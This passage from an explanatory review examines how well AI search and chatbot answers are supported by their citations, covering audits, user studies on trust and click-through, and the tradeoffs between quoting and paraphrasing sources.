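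This audit is also more lenient than the one by Onweller and colleagues, because a claim passes if any of the cited pages supports it, and overviews cite a median of eight pages. More than half of the searches were about sports, which may be easier to summarise than a research question. The figures of 89% and 77% therefore don't show that Google's overviews are better supported than reports by Claude Opus 4.5.

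Even within one audit, the result depends on whether we count claims or whole overviews. Although 89% of claims had support, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, with about 13 claims per overview, about 22% of overviews would be fully supported, so the unsupported claims must cluster in some of the overviews.

A test of whole answers gave a similarly low figure. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of tricky factual questions. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains, Oumi tested the overviews before and after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3:

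| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 85 | 91 |
| Correct answers without full support (%) | 37 | 56 |
| Both correct and fully supported (%) | 54 | 40 |

The last row multiplies the share of answers that were correct by the fraction of those that were fully supported. Oumi gives 39% for Gemini 3. Accuracy rose by 6 points, but the share of answers a reader could confirm from the links fell by about 14 points, so a more accurate system can be harder to check.

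Oumi sells models that verify claims and used one of them as the judge. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Both are fair reasons to doubt the exact percentages. But because Oumi used the same benchmark for both versions, they are less convincing explanations for the change, unless the judge treated the versions differently.

### Auditing a model is not the same as auditing a product

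Researchers often test models through an API, the interface for programmers, because it is easier to automate than a website. The results can differ a lot from what website users see. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent the same mental health questions through both. ChatGPT gave no citation in 14.5% of its answers, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5.4 mini through the API. GPT-5.4 mini had searched the web for only about half of the questions.

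The chat interface and the API also cite different sources. On one set of prompts in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), the chat interface cited 72% of all the URLs that appeared and the API cited 31%, so both cited only about 3% of them. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which covers ChatGPT versions 5.2 to 5.5, also found that the API only partly reproduced the chat interface's citations, and that the two matched better on websites than on exact pages.

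The scores from Onweller and colleagues therefore describe models inside one agent, not the research products that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. Xu and colleagues tested the actual product, but only for one country and one kind of search. The newest models in these audits are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their successors' rates could differ.

### What a corpus constraint would remove

If a system could cite only pages in a stored collection, it could not invent a source, and a cited page could not disappear. Among the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, this restriction would fix the 0% to 6% of links that failed. It would do little about the 23% to 61% of sentence-and-link pairs that failed the fact check, because most of those pairs involved a page that loaded.

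Constraining quotations as well would stop a model from altering them. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Rao and colleagues left altered quotations for a separate study and most of these products paraphrase. A model could still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation, or combine several pages badly, as AI-Q did.

The constraint also doesn't distinguish a local newspaper from a partisan imitation. Whoever builds the collection could leave such sites out, but the protection would then come from the choice of documents. Even then, a checker would have to trace each claim through its citation to the passage and assess the reliability of the source. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark for research agents covers all of these steps.

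A system limited to a fixed corpus also couldn't answer many of the questions people ask. Trending searches are largely about matches, awards and weather, and last month's copy of the web doesn't cover yesterday's game. A compromise is to save each page as the agent reads it and let the agent quote only from the saved copies, much as GopherCite quoted only from the pages it was shown. Readers could then see the text the model was given even after the page had changed, and Xu and colleagues could have checked the weather forecasts.

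## What checking a cited answer costs a reader

Saving a page keeps the evidence available, but someone still has to read it. To check a cited claim, a reader must find the relevant passage, read it and judge whether it supports the claim. The amount of work depends on what the system provides:

| What the reader gets | Finding the evidence | Judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a page | Open the page and search it | Compare the claim with whatever looks relevant |
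| Claim with a cited passage | Already done | Compare the claim with about 100 words |
| Exact quotation as the answer | Already done | Check that the context doesn't change its meaning |
| Claim that combines several sources | Repeat for each source | Compare each part, then redo the reasoning that joins them |

GopherCite's quotations back up a separate claim, so its readers also have to compare the claim with the quotations. Readers of RICHES's answers also have to compare a rewritten sentence with its original.

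### Five ways to word the same answer

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how this work changes as a system words its answers more freely. They define five kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What the system may do with its sources |
|---|---|
| Extractive | List snippets, as a search engine does |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words of its own |
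| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations, without adding or removing information |
| Entailed | Also leave things out and draw conclusions that follow from the quotations |
| Abstractive | Also add claims that no quotation supports |

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from source snippets, then rewrote each one in the last three ways, so all the versions drew on the same evidence. Worledge and colleagues also tested two systems that don't start from chosen quotations. In one, GPT-4 answered without consulting sources, and Google's Vertex software then looked for them. The other was Google's Gemini with its "double-check" feature.

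The 480 questions included ordinary Google queries, queries to be explained to a third-grader, multi-step questions and medical questions. Thirty-one paid annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They then judged, with a timer running, whether the citations for each sentence together supported everything the sentence said.

The support figures in this table come from the paper's counts of failures:

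| Version | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Fully supported sentences (%) | Cited but not fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90 | 3 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89 | 8 |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85 | 12 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-4 with sources added afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43 | 18 |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17 | 13 |

The remaining sentences had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. The sentences in the last column matter more for checking because they look supported until someone reads the source. They were about four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones.

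Checking also took longer as the wording became freer. A paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer to check than a quoted one, and a sentence from GPT-4 with sources added afterwards took about three times as long. Bad citations don't explain the pattern, because it held among fully supported sentences. The number of citations doesn't explain it either, because Gemini gave only one per cited sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any of the versions built from quotations.

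These times leave out the search for the evidence. The annotators saw the source snippets next to the answer, with the cited words highlighted. They were also instructed to trust that every quotation was exact, because a program had already matched the words to the source. Enforcing exact quotations can therefore save a careful reader from having to compare the words with the source.

The advantage of quotation shrinks when a reader checks a whole answer, because quoted answers are longer. Even so, entailed and abstractive answers took about as long to check as quoted ones, or longer, despite having far fewer words.

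### Why freer wording was more useful

Worledge and colleagues report that perceived usefulness was over 200% higher for answers GPT-4 wrote without sources than for extractive answers. That can't be a rise in the average rating, because the largest possible rise, from 1 to 3, is exactly 200%. The size of the gain is therefore hard to interpret, but on all four sets of questions, usefulness rose as the wording became freer.

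One question was whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from the same country. The quoted answer is four sentences about the films and their directors, without a yes or no. The entailed answer begins with "No" and names one Argentine and one British director. Among quoted answers to multi-step questions, about half of those rated below the top for usefulness gave the premises without the conclusion.

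About a fifth of the quoted answers to medical questions didn't get the top rating for usefulness, usually because they were too long. Some quoted answers meant for third-graders used words like "bicameral" and "synodical", since few web pages are written for children. When a quoted answer didn't get the top rating, the entailed version did about 90% of the time.

Each of these improvements gives the reader more to check. To confirm the "No", a reader has to find each director's nationality in the quotations and compare them. Simpler wording can also hide a change of meaning. In the third-grader example, the source says the Episcopal Church emphasizes "shared authority", and the entailed version says its members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". Sharing authority doesn't require everyone to agree, so the entailed version goes beyond its source, although Worledge and colleagues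 present it as a successful simplification.

The ratings also measure how useful an answer seemed, and the annotators often couldn't tell whether it was correct. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where the sources already contain what the user needs in a suitable form. They expect experts to keep checking work that requires paraphrase or inference, such as simplifying a medical record for a patient. They also suggest quoting only the most important claims and writing the rest freely.

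### Linking each number to its source

When the source is a table of data, a system can link individual words and numbers in its answer to the table. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had GPT models describe basketball games this way. The model writes a reference to the field that holds the visiting team's city, and a program replaces it with the value, such as "Portland". A reader who hovers over the word sees which field it came from.

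The references pointed to the right field more than 99% of the time. Searching the table for matching values after the text was written found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because a number like 9 can appear in dozens of places. Matching afterwards works much better for quotations, since a long sentence rarely occurs twice.

Sixty people each checked four game summaries, two with references and two without. About half the summaries contained one wrong number. With references, people took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, or about 20% less. They also found the task easier and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at spotting errors.

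The test probably favoured the references, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues created each error by pointing a reference at the wrong field, so hovering over the number revealed the mistake. In one practice example, a player's "38 points" was actually a team's shooting percentage. A mistake in the words around a number would have no reference to check.

References can also make answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally and 21 when it wrote with references. GPT-4 gave only one or two fewer acceptable answers with references, depending on the method.

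More recent tools show similarly mixed results. *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on a web page, cut average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds but saved almost no time on incorrect answers. *HANSEL* (2026) found that interactive views of the evidence helped people verify a web agent's answers faster, but its timings cover only trials in which people reached the correct answer. The order of the evidence may matter more. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people successfully verified 94% of claims after reading an average of 2.5 sentences when the evidence was ranked, compared with 74% after 3.9 sentences when they saw an unranked selection.

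### Do citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

Some participants saw links that a Google search had found for the answer, and others saw random links taken from other people's questions. In a regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. Random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations.

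Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is thin. The only direct comparison they report covers random citations that people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, which did not differ significantly from 7.73. They also treat about 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

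People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but checking may not have been the cause. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. In their study, checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. People who found a random link this way did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

The evidence that people reward irrelevant citations is stronger in Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. On their public website, users compared answers from two anonymous search-based models and cast 12,652 votes. The analysis assumes that

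log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (citations in A − citations in B)

with the difference in citations put on a standard scale. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The value of β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in either kind would win about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

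Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, so length might explain part of the result. But if users regularly checked the sources, supporting citations should have helped much more than irrelevant ones.

### How often people open the links

The available figures measure different things:

| Setting | What counts | Rate |
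|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews, browsing logs | Visits that led to a click on a cited link | About 1% |
| ChatGPT, 12 students judging accuracy | Clicks on references | About 12% |
| ChatGPT, the same students | Hovering over references | About 22% |
| Trust experiment by Ding and colleagues | Answers with a citation that someone hovered over | 10% |
| The same experiment | People who hovered at least once | 42% |
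| UK survey of ChatGPT users | People who say they click through to links | One in four |

The first figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. The figure is probably somewhat too low, because the study counted only the first three cited links and collected them in April, by which time some overviews may have changed. Many searches don't need checking, and people may have checked some answers through ordinary search results, which they clicked on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one.

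In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) instructed twelve students to evaluate the accuracy of each chatbot answer but didn't tell them to use the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on all nine chatbots, and satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they rarely opened the sources even though their task was to judge accuracy.

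The survey figure in Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, is consistent with the browsing logs, because a quarter of users could click links now and then while nearly all answers went unchecked. The trust experiment shows the same difference between counting people and counting answers.

### Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

If hardly anyone opens the links, making answers easier to check might seem pointless. One reply is that a few careful readers can protect the rest. Suppose that n people see the same unsupported claim, a share c of them check it, and each checker notices the problem with probability d. If they act independently,

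chance that someone notices = 1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ

With c at 1% and d at 50%, the chance is 0.5% for one reader, 39% for 100 and over 99% for 1,000.

For this to work, many people have to see the same answer. That is plausible for a published report, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so only one person is likely to see it. Whoever finds a mistake also needs a way to get it corrected or to warn the others. And the checkers must not all miss the same mistake. If a quotation leaves out a qualification that only a specialist would know to look for, a thousand ordinary readers may be no more likely than one to notice.

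Specialists are also short of time to check citations. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 88% of 203 participants named time as an obstacle, and 43% named unfamiliarity with the field. Better displays may not solve this problem. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets claims beside their evidence, and over half the participants said that time constraints kept them from engaging properly, though the study had limited them to about 20 minutes.

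A few checkers are enough to measure how reliable a system is. If 11% of its claims lack support, a random sample of 1,000 claims would estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. The result can help someone choose between systems, and it gives a company a reason to improve its system, but it doesn't tell a reader which claims are wrong.

### Can software do the checking?

An automatic checker can examine every claim, even in an answer that only one person sees. It needs the text that the system cited, so a stored corpus and exact quotations both help.

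Its verdicts must be accurate enough to be useful. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 claims lack support, and that the checker catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 88 | 22 |
| Supported claims | 89 | 801 |

A reader would examine 177 claims instead of 1,000, and only 2.7% of the claims the checker passed would lack support. Half the flags would be false alarms, which is tolerable if rechecking is quick. A lenient checker would help much less. In the TREC comparison, GPT-4o found no support in about half as many pairs as the human assessors did, and a checker that missed half of the 110 unsupported claims would pass 55 of them.

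The 11 users surveyed for *RefVerifier* (2026), an automatic citation checker, were ready to recheck claims marked "Not Supported" but wary of accepting "Support" without review. That caution is reasonable, since the errors a checker misses are among the claims it marks "Support". But users save no time if they review all of those claims too, so tests against human labels have to show that "Support" verdicts are reliable enough for people to accept most of them unchecked.
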